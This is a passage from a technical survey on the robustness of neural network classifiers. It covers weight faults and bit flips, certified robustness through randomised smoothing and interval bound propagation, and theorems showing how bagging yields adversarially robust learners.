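|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0142 | 0.0128 |
| 3 | 0.0168 | 0.0312 |
| 5 | 0.0211 | 0.0687 |

Dropout made the intact network slightly worse but greatly reduced the damage from failures. When four hidden units (20%) failed, the error was 30% higher than with no failures, and when seven failed, it was 180% higher. Whether losing 20% of the units is tolerable depends on the application, and results from one tiny network aren't enough to set a general threshold.

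### Training against the worst change

Training against worst-case weight changes applies the min-max objective of adversarial training to the weights:

minimise over w: max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v).

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the attack from interfering with training by discarding the attack's change to the weights after every step:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w.
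2. Set v = ρg/‖g‖₂, the worst change if the loss were linear.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + v.
4. Return to w and update it using the gradient from step 3.

This takes two gradient calculations per step and favours flat minima. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 1 in every direction. The first is better under the ordinary training loss. With ρ = 0.1, however, its worst-case loss is about 0.5, compared with about 0.015 for the second, so the flatter minimum is better under the sharpness-aware objective. As with attacks on inputs, step 2 only approximates the worst change.

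*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) combines attacks on weights and inputs:

minimise over w: max over v of the average over examples of [ max over allowed r of L(w + v; x + r, y) ],

where the change to each layer's weights is at most a fraction γ of their size. A relative limit makes sense because ReLU networks can give the same predictions with differently scaled weights. The aim is better robustness to input changes on new examples, rather than tolerance of faulty hardware. When Ye and colleagues tested the method on drifting weights, it did about as well as ordinary training on MNIST and worst of all the methods on CIFAR-10. They say the attack on the weights was so strong that training failed.

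For deliberate bit flips, Stutz and colleagues limited the number of flips instead of the length of v. Their attack follows the gradient, keeps the changes to the weights that moved furthest, and flips at most one bit in each. Training against this attack reduced the error from above 90% to 26.2% under up to 320 flips, though the true worst-case error could be higher.

### Does robustness to inputs help with weights?

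A linear classifier shows how adversarial training can make a model more robust to input changes but less robust to weight changes. With weights w, input x and margin m, the classifier tolerates changes of less than m/‖w‖₁ to every input coordinate, or less than m/‖x‖₁ to every weight. If training halves the margin and cuts ‖w‖₁ by three quarters, the tolerated input change doubles but the tolerated weight change halves. This applies to weight changes of a fixed absolute size, like those Tsai and colleagues tested, and doesn't directly explain sensitivity to weights that become zero.

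Dangarikar and Merkel found that adversarial training made a network more sensitive to zeroed weights. They also tested whether pruning increased this sensitivity, since pruning removes the smallest weights and might make each remaining weight matter more. They removed up to 80% of the weights in adversarially trained MNIST networks, retrained the networks, and then set further weights to zero.

When 40% of the weights left after pruning were set to zero, average clean accuracy was 70% without pruning, 94% with 40% pruned and 72% with 80% pruned. When 80% were set to zero, every network's accuracy was close to chance. Pruning had no consistent effect, but the standard deviation for the unpruned network was 31 points over five runs, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training produces a decision boundary that faults easily disrupt,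 but they did not test this. The adversarially trained networks also had five more epochs of training than the ordinary ones, which could have contributed to the difference.

Training a network on weight errors doesn't necessarily make it more robust to errors in its inputs. When Stutz and colleagues flipped 0.5% of the input bits, a network trained on random weight errors had a test error of 22.4%, compared with 22.8% for a similar network trained without them.

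### Guarantees for changed weights

Evans and Tanner proved a lower bound on the size of any weight change that can alter a correct prediction. Let γ now be the correct class's lead over the next-highest score, and let K limit how much the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. The prediction cannot change if

‖v‖₂ < γ/(√2 K).

This bound holds for any network and for changes in several layers at once, provided K is a valid limit. For one image and a ResNet-18, γ was 2.55 and K about 564, which gives a safe distance of 0.0032. Spread evenly over 11 million weights, that is about one millionth per weight. Pruning 10% of the weights stayed within the safe distance, moving them by only 0.0020, because the smallest weights are removed first. The label changed when 17% were pruned. However, K was estimated from the network's behaviour at its current weights, so this example is not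 a strict certificate.

If only the last layer changes, the smallest change that can make the two classes' scores equal is exactly γ/(√2‖z‖₂), where z is that layer's input. Evans and Tanner also derived exact formulas for earlier layers, assuming that the later layers are locally invertible.

In 2020, *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* introduced a way to compute a range of weight changes that provably cannot cause the errors an attacker wants. If the range allows every weight to change by half a rounding step, quantisation cannot alter the prediction.

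For bit flips, Zhang and colleagues replace one weight with a range containing every value the flips could produce. They calculate how much the network's outputs could change, and use a slower exact method if the result is inconclusive. The proofs cover up to four flipped bits in a single parameter. In tests on 8-bit MNIST networks, the faster method proved more than 98% of the sampled parameters safe for fixed inputs, and about 95–96% when the inputs could also change slightly.

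Zhang and colleagues also checked small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They proved 98–99.9% of the parameters safe, but a network is safe only if all its parameters are. Of 165 tasks, they proved 14 completely safe, and in 133 they found a harmful attack that changes a single parameter. The check ran out of time on the other 18.

The bootstrap and adversarial training against input changes offer no guarantee for changed weights. Bagging's theorems concern training data, but counting votes also gives a guarantee against faulty weights. In the earlier vote of 150 to 100, the leading class still wins if faults completely corrupt any 24 models, as long as the faults stay within those models, for example because each has its own memory.

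Dropout's guarantees cover only average damage. McAllester's bound covers weights that are randomly deleted or altered by normally distributed noise. Blanchet and colleagues' theorem covers independent failures of units in the last hidden layer, if the hardware scales up the surviving units' outputs to keep each unit's average output the same. Neither result limits the damage when an attacker chooses which weights to change.

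## Proving that a single prediction cannot be changed

Adversarial training can make attacks fail more often, but it does not prove that a better attack would fail on a particular input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They attacked an image of an eight with 200 steps of gradient ascent from each of ten random starts, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified the worst image they found as "eight". An exhaustive search then found another image within the same limit that the network classified as "two".

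Exhaustive search takes too long for most networks, but two faster methods can also produce a certificate. Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. Bound propagation calculates a range that contains every output the network could produce.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often gives to x plus random noise, where the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives class A with probability at least p₁ and every other class with probability at most p₂. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

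R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If p₂ = 1 − p₁, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

If σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, R is about 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. An adversary could change one pixel value by 0.64, or all 3,072 values of a small colour image by almost 3/255 each, without changing which class wins the vote.

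To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst classifier that gives A for 90% of the noisy copies. When an adversary moves the input, the copies move with it. The worst classifier gives A everywhere except beyond a flat boundary 0.64 away in the direction of the move. A move of 0.3 lowers A's share of the votes to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Since such a classifier is possible, the vote shares alone are not enough to prove a larger radius.

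The theorem is consistent with the first section, where resistance to random noise proved little about the worst case, because the noise here is much larger than the radius it certifies. For the linear classifier from that section, an adversary needs a change of Euclidean length 0.32 to overcome a score of 1. With σ = 0.5, the classifier answers correctly for 74% of noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.32. The noise in each copy has a typical length of 16, 50 times that radius.

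Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies, and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies, and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound p₁ on its probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p₁ is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p₁). Otherwise, give no answer.

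About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.9. Even a unanimous vote gives only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. For each input, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 0.1%. The certificate covers only the vote, so f has no guarantee when deployed without the noise.

### Getting the copies to agree

More noise increases the radius for a given vote share but also makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. They trained the base network on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images usually fails on noisy ones.

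Adversarial training can improve the base network further. Microsoft's *Provable guarantees come to the rescue to break attack-defense cycle* describes a method that attacks the smoothed classifier during training. The attack follows the gradient averaged over several noisy copies of the input, and the network is then trained to classify the altered input correctly.

Another approach uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. The theorem still applies, because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. But the denoiser sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and produces a misleading image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that causes the most harmful errors and train the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives their comparison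 of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 43.0% (75.0%) | 22.0% (66.0%) |
| Adversarially trained for the vote (2019) | 63.4% (80.1%) | 39.6% (62.2%) |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on its output (2022) | 57.0% (79.0%) | 42.8% (72.8%) |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on its worst output (2025) | 62.8% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) |

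On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 79% clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had certified 49%, with 67% clean accuracy. The new system also uses far larger networks, and the 74% was measured on only 100 images, so its sampling error is about nine percentage points either way.

Ensembles help for the same reason that bagging reduces variance. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) averages the outputs of k networks with different random seeds before each vote. If the networks' reactions to the noise have correlation ζ, averaging multiplies the variance from the noise by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, the same factor as in the earlier bagging formula.

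Suppose a single network gives the leading class 90% of the votes, and its lead over the only other class is normally distributed across noisy copies. Averaging ten such networks with ζ = 0.6 cuts the variance to 64%, which raises the vote share to about 94.5% and the radius from 0.64 to 0.80. Classifying more copies with one network would only measure its existing vote share more precisely, not raise it. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average certified radius of ensembles of 3 to 10 networks was 5–21% larger than their best member's.

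### Why ordinary bagging and dropout don't give this certificate

Bagging also takes a vote over random variations, but the variations are in the training data, so every model receives the same altered test input and every vote can change.

Dropout normally adds noise only during training, as do the noise-training defences that did poorly in the earlier tests. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) also add noise at test time, using an earlier form of smoothing that gives a guarantee.

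Monte Carlo dropout does keep the deletions at test time, but it deletes too little. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, show what is needed. For each vote they keep k randomly chosen pixels out of d and mark the rest as missing, with a code that differs from black. If an adversary changes ρ pixels, a copy avoids all of them with probability

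C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. For MNIST images with 784 pixels, k = 45 and ρ = 8, this is 62%. The attack can therefore change at most 38% of the votes, and a class with more than 88% keeps its majority. The certificates for bagging against poisoned data rest on the same argument, with training examples in place of pixels.

This classifier was right on about 97% of test images, and its median certificate covered any change to eight pixels. By contrast, with a dropout rate of 0.5 on the input, a changed pixel remains in half of the copies and could change half of the votes, so even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. Dropping only hidden units gives no certificate either, because the altered pixels enter the network every time.

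### Passing an interval through a network

Smoothing treats the network as a black box. Bound propagation uses the weights instead, and its certificates have no sampling error. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a score that means "yes" if it is positive:

- a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score = a − 2b − 0.4

For the input (0.5, 0.3), a is 1.3, b is 0.2 and the score is 0.5. If an adversary may change each input by up to 0.1, interval bound propagation works as follows:

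1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. a therefore lies between 1.0 and 1.6, and b between 0 and 0.4.
3. The score is at least 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2 and at most 1.6 − 0 − 0.4 = 1.2.

The lower limit is negative, so there is no certificate. If the adversary can change each input by at most 0.05, a is at least 1.15 and b is at most 0.3. The score is then at least 0.15, which proves the answer stays "yes".

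The prediction is actually safe at 0.1 as well, because throughout that range the score simplifies to 3x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.2. The interval is too wide because it combines the smallest a, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the largest b, which requires x₁ = 0.6. In deep networks these errors build up from layer to layer.

More exact verifiers split the problem into cases according to which hidden units are active, then bound each case. If 30 units could be either active or inactive, there can be about a billion cases, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. By contrast, interval propagation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

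### Training on the upper bound

Certified training uses such bounds during training. Gowal and colleagues minimise

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the worst scores the intervals allow).

Training starts with κ = 1 and no perturbation, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and widens the intervals. In the small example, the logistic loss is 0.47 without an attack and 0.60 under the worst real attack. At the interval's lower limit of −0.2, the loss is 0.80, which is above the threshold of ln 2 (0.69), so the interval does not prove that the prediction cannot be changed.

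Training can tighten the interval by changing the network. If a single hidden unit computed max(0, 3x₂), the scores near this input would be the same, but the interval would be exact, running from 0.2 to 0.8. But the loss also penalises useful combinations of features whose effects partly cancel, even when no real attack could exploit them. This limits what the network can learn and lowers its clean accuracy. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that the resulting networks have sparser activations.

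Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results than training with looser ones. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), this is because looser bounds change more smoothly as the weights change.

The best recent methods therefore mix the interval bound with adversarial examples:

(1 − α) × (loss at an attacked input) + α × (loss from the intervals).

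Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. The mixture may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that a prediction cannot be changed. A more exact verifier has to check each prediction after training.

De Palma also trains the certifiable "student" network to reproduce the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's predicted probabilities instead. It penalises the student when its predictions on an attacked image differ from the teacher's predictions on the clean image, while the interval loss keeps the student verifiable.

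### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Melis and colleagues compared teachers and students with the same architecture. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set and limit per value | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
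| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The true worst-case accuracy on the test images lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, these differ by less than one percentage point. For its teacher, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0% to 42%. The teachers' certified accuracy is given as "about 0%" because the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each, which doesn't show that the teachers are vulnerable. A user who needs proof loses about 20 points of clean accuracy here, but only five points of accuracy under attack.

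Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images in 2018. *CTBENCH* found that newer methods lose much of their claimed advantage once the older ones are properly tuned. Its tuned version of pure interval training certifies 35.28%, almost as many as Melis and colleagues' student. The student's main improvement is in clean accuracy, which rose from 48.51% to 53.69%. At 2/255, certified accuracy also rose, from 55.99% to 65.08%. Melis and colleagues list one higher result at 8/255, 40.39% for SortNet, a specialised architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change.

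It is less clear which kind of teacher signal works better. De Palma's method certified 64.60% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 in the original experiments, but only 59.80% when Melis and colleagues reran it with their own teacher. They acknowledge that further tuning might reduce the difference.

The gap is much wider when the comparison includes the best adversarially trained models. The next table compares certified results with the strongest attack-based results from the earlier section on testing, at the same perturbation size. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

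| Data set and limit | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 35.8% (53.7%) | 75.3% (93.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 62.8% (75.2%) | 87.3% (95.5%) |
| ImageNet, Euclidean length 2 | 40% (68%) | 70.4% (83.9%) |

Some of this gap comes from the networks with attack-based scores being larger and trained on more data. The rest comes both from real differences in robustness and from safe predictions that the verifiers failed to prove safe, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

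### Cost and scope

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds in 2019. An ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds but gave no certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces much of the sampling with a direct calculation on class probabilities, and reports that this reduces the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold.

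The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces computation further by accepting a weaker guarantee. It approves a prediction that passes a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and sets the threshold using unlabelled examples from the same population. On ImageNet, this needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are both approved and successfully attacked, so it does not certify individual predictions. Since it approved only 56% of the inputs, up to about 9% of the approved predictions could be successfully attacked, with no way to tell which ones.

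A real certificate also helps when a user can't tell whether someone has already altered an input. If the certified radius around the received input is at least as large as the alteration, the original input would have had the same prediction. But an adversary can still alter an input so that the vote is nearly tied, and the system then often gives no answer.

The certified changes are small, especially for large images. On a standard ImageNet image with 150,528 values, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 allows a change of only 0.4/255 to every value. Covering 8/255 per value would take a radius of about 12. The largest radius Hedayatnia and colleagues report is 3, at which they certified 29% of images. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so the radius can grow with the resolution. But Microsoft warns that changing a few pixels can still fool networks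 at very high resolution.

Other perturbation sets need their own proofs. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, certified 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet against any brightness change of up to 40%. Such a change can move pixel values much further than 8/255, but it moves them all by the same rule, so an adversary has far less choice.

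## Bagging adversarially trained models

Suppose an adversary can turn a photograph of a cat into three altered versions, and three adversarially trained models classify them as follows.

| Altered version | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | cat | dog | cat |

The adversary can fool any one of these models, but it must submit the same image to all three. No version of the image fools more than one model, so the majority vote is right on every version. If model B also answered "dog" to version 1, the vote would be wrong on that version.

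Shared weaknesses can make a vote less robust than its members. Suppose models A, B and C vote on three photographs, and a single altered version of each photograph fools two of them: A and B on the first, B and C on the second, and A and C on the third. Each model withstands attack on one photograph, but the vote fails on all three. A vote's robust error is at most twice the average robust error of its members, because at least half the models must be wrong wherever the vote is wrong.

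An ensemble helps if its members fail on different inputs. Two theorems from 2026 show that bagging can produce such members, given enough data and exact training.

### Bagging without an adversary

Bagging has a proven advantage in ordinary learning, where test inputs are unperturbed. Suppose a class of models with VC dimension d contains one that makes no mistakes. With probability 1 − δ, any model in the class that fits the training data has an error of at most e, given roughly (d log(1/e) + log(1/δ))/e examples. For some classes, no method that outputs a single member of the class can do better.

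*Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that bagging removes the factor log(1/e), giving the best possible rate for any method, up to a constant. The theorem requires 18 ln(2n/δ) bags, which is 262 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The first method to reach this rate, published in 2016, would need about 5,300 samples with carefully chosen overlaps for the same number of examples.

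Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, showed that three models are enough if each trains on a separate third of the data. Their vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, and models trained on separate data rarely make the same mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

10⁷ × (d + log(1/δ))/n.

Even for d = 1 and 95% confidence, this is below 100% only with more than about 40 million examples. The theorem shows how the error shrinks as the data set grows, but it gives no useful figure for a data set of realistic size.

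When there is an adversary, bagging can reduce the amount of training data needed by far more than a logarithmic factor, because in the 2019 counterexample choosing a single model fails no matter how much data there is.

### Montasser's algorithm

Montasser combines bagging with robust empirical risk minimisation:

1. Pick a random whole number t from n/4 to n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
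3. Find a model in the class with the fewest worst-case errors on this sample.
4. Repeat until there are N models, and let them vote.

Under the conditions in the first section, the vote's robust error is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. The random cut-off t serves only to make the guarantee hold with high probability rather than on average.

This bound is the same for every perturbation set. Unlike the earlier bound for a single model, it does not include the logarithm of the number of altered versions, but it requires training many models.

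The 2019 method for learning these classes also combined models, but it could need on the order of n^d training runs, or 10¹⁵ for 1,000 examples and d = 5. It also had to train its models in sequence, while bagged models can train in parallel.

### Exchanging the worst case and the average

Imagine 100 models and an input with 100 altered versions, where each model fails on a different version. There are two ways to summarise their weakness:

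- **Average of the worst cases:** find the worst version for each model, then count how many models fail. The answer is 100%.
- **Worst case of the average:** for each version, find the share of models that fail, then take the version with the largest share. The answer is 1%.

The average of the worst cases is the chance that an adversary can fool a randomly chosen model. The majority vote fails only if a single perturbed version of the input fools at least half the models, so it depends on the worst case of the average, which is the largest fraction of models that any one version fools. Montasser proved that this fraction becomes small for most inputs as the amount of training data grows, even for classes of models where the average of the worst cases does not.

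The proof works because the adversary has to choose one version of each input for all the models. If the models are trained on independent samples from the population, the version that fools the largest share of them depends on how such models behave in general, not on any one training sample. So we can fix a rule in advance that replaces every input with that version.

With this rule fixed, the problem becomes ordinary learning on the altered inputs. The VC dimension is still at most d, and each model is right on its altered training examples because it is right on every version of them. By ordinary learning theory, two independently trained models are both wrong on the same random input with probability at most a constant times d/n. If half of all models fail on an input, two random models both fail there a quarter of the time, so the share of such inputs is at most four times that bound.

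An adversary who attacks a single model can choose the altered input after seeing that model. The rule for altering inputs would then depend on the training sample, and the argument would no longer hold.

In practice all the bags come from one data set, so the proof needs a further step. Montasser leaves out each training example in turn, forms the vote from the rest, and tests the vote on every altered version of the missing example. Models trained on an example never fail on it, and about 37% of bootstrap samples omit it, so the failure rate among models not trained on it is at most 2.718 times the overall rate. The n tests therefore produce at most a constant times d failures. Because each vote is formed without the example it is tested on, this also bounds the expected robust error on new examples.

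### How many models the vote needs

Montasser first analyses an ideal vote among models trained on all possible bootstrap samples, then shows that models trained on N random samples give nearly the same vote shares. The shares must be close for every input and every altered version of it at once, and the number of models needed depends on the dual VC dimension, d\*. This is the largest number of models for which the inputs can produce every possible combination of answers. It is the ordinary VC dimension with the roles of models and inputs exchanged.

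Rules that label numbers "yes" at or above a threshold have a dual VC dimension of 1. With thresholds of 1 and 2, for example, the inputs 0, 1.5 and 3 produce no–no, yes–no and yes–yes, but no input produces no–yes. Rules that label numbers "yes" inside an interval have a dual VC dimension of 2. Two overlapping intervals can produce all four combinations, but three intervals have only six endpoints, too few to produce all eight.

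Montasser's algorithm needs on the order of d\* + log(1/δ) models to keep every vote share within 12.5 percentage points of the ideal one. So wherever more than 75% of the ideal vote is correct, more than 62.5% of the actual vote is too.

For linear classifiers d\* equals d, so a class with 1,000 weights needs on the order of 1,000 models. In general d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

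Some classes require this many models. Montasser constructed classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which any learner that makes fewer than d\* calls to robust minimisation fails on some population, with robust error above 20% with probability at least one third. This holds however many examples the learner has and however it combines the models. In a small example with d = 1 and d\* = 3, each altered input fools at most one model.

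| Altered input | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Q | no | no | **yes** | no |

A learner with only models 1 and 2 gets the same pair of answers for P and Q, although the correct answers differ. The construction shuffles the inputs at random, so their other features do not help the learner tell P and Q apart. If the learner also has any third model, a majority vote is correct on both.

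This lower bound applies to the number of training runs, not the achievable error. It covers only learners that use the class through robust minimisation, and many classes need far fewer models. Still, robust learning differs from ordinary learning, where three models are always enough.

### A proof by counting

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate in September 2026, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. AI models helped to develop both proofs. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps or drops each training example by a coin flip, then trains a model with the fewest worst-case errors on the examples kept. The ideal version takes a vote among models trained on all 2ⁿ subsets of the n training examples.

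As in Montasser's proof, they leave out each example in turn and test the vote on it. If some model in the class withstands every allowed change to the data, at most 60d of the n tests can fail. The argument needs only counting:

1. Call an example hard if the vote formed without it fails on one of its altered versions. Fix one such version for each hard example, and let q be the number of hard examples.
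2. Half of all subsets omit a given hard example. The vote among their models is wrong on the fixed version, so at least half of those models fail on it. That is at least a quarter of all models.
3. On average, then, a model fails on at least a quarter of the q fixed versions. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the models fail on a fifth of them or more.
4. On q inputs, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers (for q ≥ d). Some single pattern with at least q/5 failures must therefore come from a share of at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
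5. A model never fails on an altered version of an example it trained on. Every subset behind this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.
6. Together, steps 4 and 5 give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot exceed 60d.

For example, when d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, which is a contradiction.

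The expected robust error of a vote formed from n − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/n. For 50,000 examples and d = 10, this is 1.2%. Such proofs rarely give so small an explicit constant, but nobody can compute a vote over 2^50,000 subsets.

To get a guarantee with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a vote from the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, then take a majority of those votes. A data set of 50,000 examples requires about 37,500 votes. Each vote can use random subsets instead of the full set of subsets, but it still needs on the order of d\* + log(n/δ) models, about as many as Montasser's algorithm needs in total.

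They also show that a single model can replace the vote in classes whose projection number k is finite. The projection number is the smallest number, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of models, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a share 1/k of the collection dissents. A learner can output that member, with a robust error on the order of (kd log k + log(1/δ))/n. In the 2019 counterexample k must be infinite, since no single-model method works there.

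### Data that no model fits perfectly

The results so far assume that some model in the class has almost no robust error. This is doubtful for photographs, since even the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack.

Let R\* be the lowest robust error of any model in the class, and let s = (d + log(1/δ))/n. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a version of binomial bagging has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust error of at most

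R\* + C × (√(R\* × s) + s),

where C is an unspecified constant. If s is 0.001 and we ignore C, the excess over R\* is 0.1 percentage points for R\* = 0, 1.1 points for R\* = 10% and 1.7 points for R\* = 25%. Learning is therefore slower when even the best model makes mistakes.

The method averages the share of "yes" votes over many starting portions of the data, because a plain majority vote discards how close each vote was. It then uses a held-out third of the examples to choose how large the average share must be for the answer to be "yes".

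Montasser also covers this case. The method first finds the largest part of the training data that some model fits robustly. It then uses boosting, which trains bagged ensembles in sequence, with each concentrating on earlier mistakes, and combines their votes. The resulting bound has an extra factor of log n in its main term, which is about 11 for n = 50,000 examples.

### "No additional cost" and the need for more data

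Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". This is compatible with the 2018 proof that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, because the two results involve different comparisons.

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee must hold for every population. For linear classifiers with 10,000 weights (d = 10,000), ordinary and robust learning both need on the order of a million examples to guarantee an error of 1% on every population that some classifier in the class fits perfectly.

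The population in the 2018 proof is far easier than that. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 coordinates, one example was enough for ordinary learning and ten for robust learning. Both numbers are far below a million, but the easy population helps ordinary learning more. To simplify the formulas, Schmidt and colleagues chose a noise level at which one example is enough for ordinary learning.

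The "cost" also counts only examples, not the computation needed to train many models. The bound does not guarantee that robust models can be as accurate as ordinary ones, because it compares the vote with R\*, which can be much higher than the lowest clean error. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, where high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy, a learner that met the new bound would still have to give up clean accuracy.

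### Why the theorems give no figure for a deep network

Both theorems require exact robust minimisation, meaning that each model must withstand every allowed change to its training examples, or as many as the model class permits. Adversarial training only approximates this. A small shortfall would probably weaken the bounds only slightly, but neither paper proves this.

The minimisation procedure also needs a specified perturbation set, which rules out open-ended changes such as rewording a request to a language model.

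The bound is useful only if the VC dimension d is finite and much smaller than the number of examples n. If the VC dimension of a ResNet-18 is at least as large as its number of weights, 11 million, the bound 60d/n falls below 100% only with more than 660 million training images. With 50,000 images, the bound guarantees an expected robust error of at most 10% only if d is at most 83. The number of models required may also be impractical, since d\* for a large network could be in the millions or higher too.

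The best CIFAR-10 networks rely on images generated by diffusion models, and these images violate the assumption that training examples are independent draws from the population.

The bounds cover the worst class, population and perturbation set. Real networks may do much better, so these results don't show that bagging would fail for deep networks.

### Shared weaknesses in real networks

Whether an ensemble of networks gains robustness depends on how similar their weaknesses are. Suppose three linear classifiers like the earlier one, with 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, each give an input a score of 2 in favour of the correct answer. An adversary who can change every coordinate by 0.03 can lower any one score by 3, which changes the answer. If the three classifiers are identical, averaging their scores does not help. If the signs of their weights are unrelated, the weights partly cancel,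 so the adversary can lower the average by only about 1.5 and the answer stays correct.

Neural networks trained separately on the same data tend to behave like identical classifiers. *DVERGE* (2020) reports that adversarial examples made for one network reliably mislead others trained on the same data set, and attributes this to features that the networks share. Its method identifies the features that make each network vulnerable, then trains the networks in turn so that these features overlap less.

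In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) instead train the networks to have less aligned gradients, so that a change to the input that raises one network's loss does not tend to raise the others'. They report that this significantly improves robustness to transferred attacks, which an attacker prepares on a substitute model without access to the real one.

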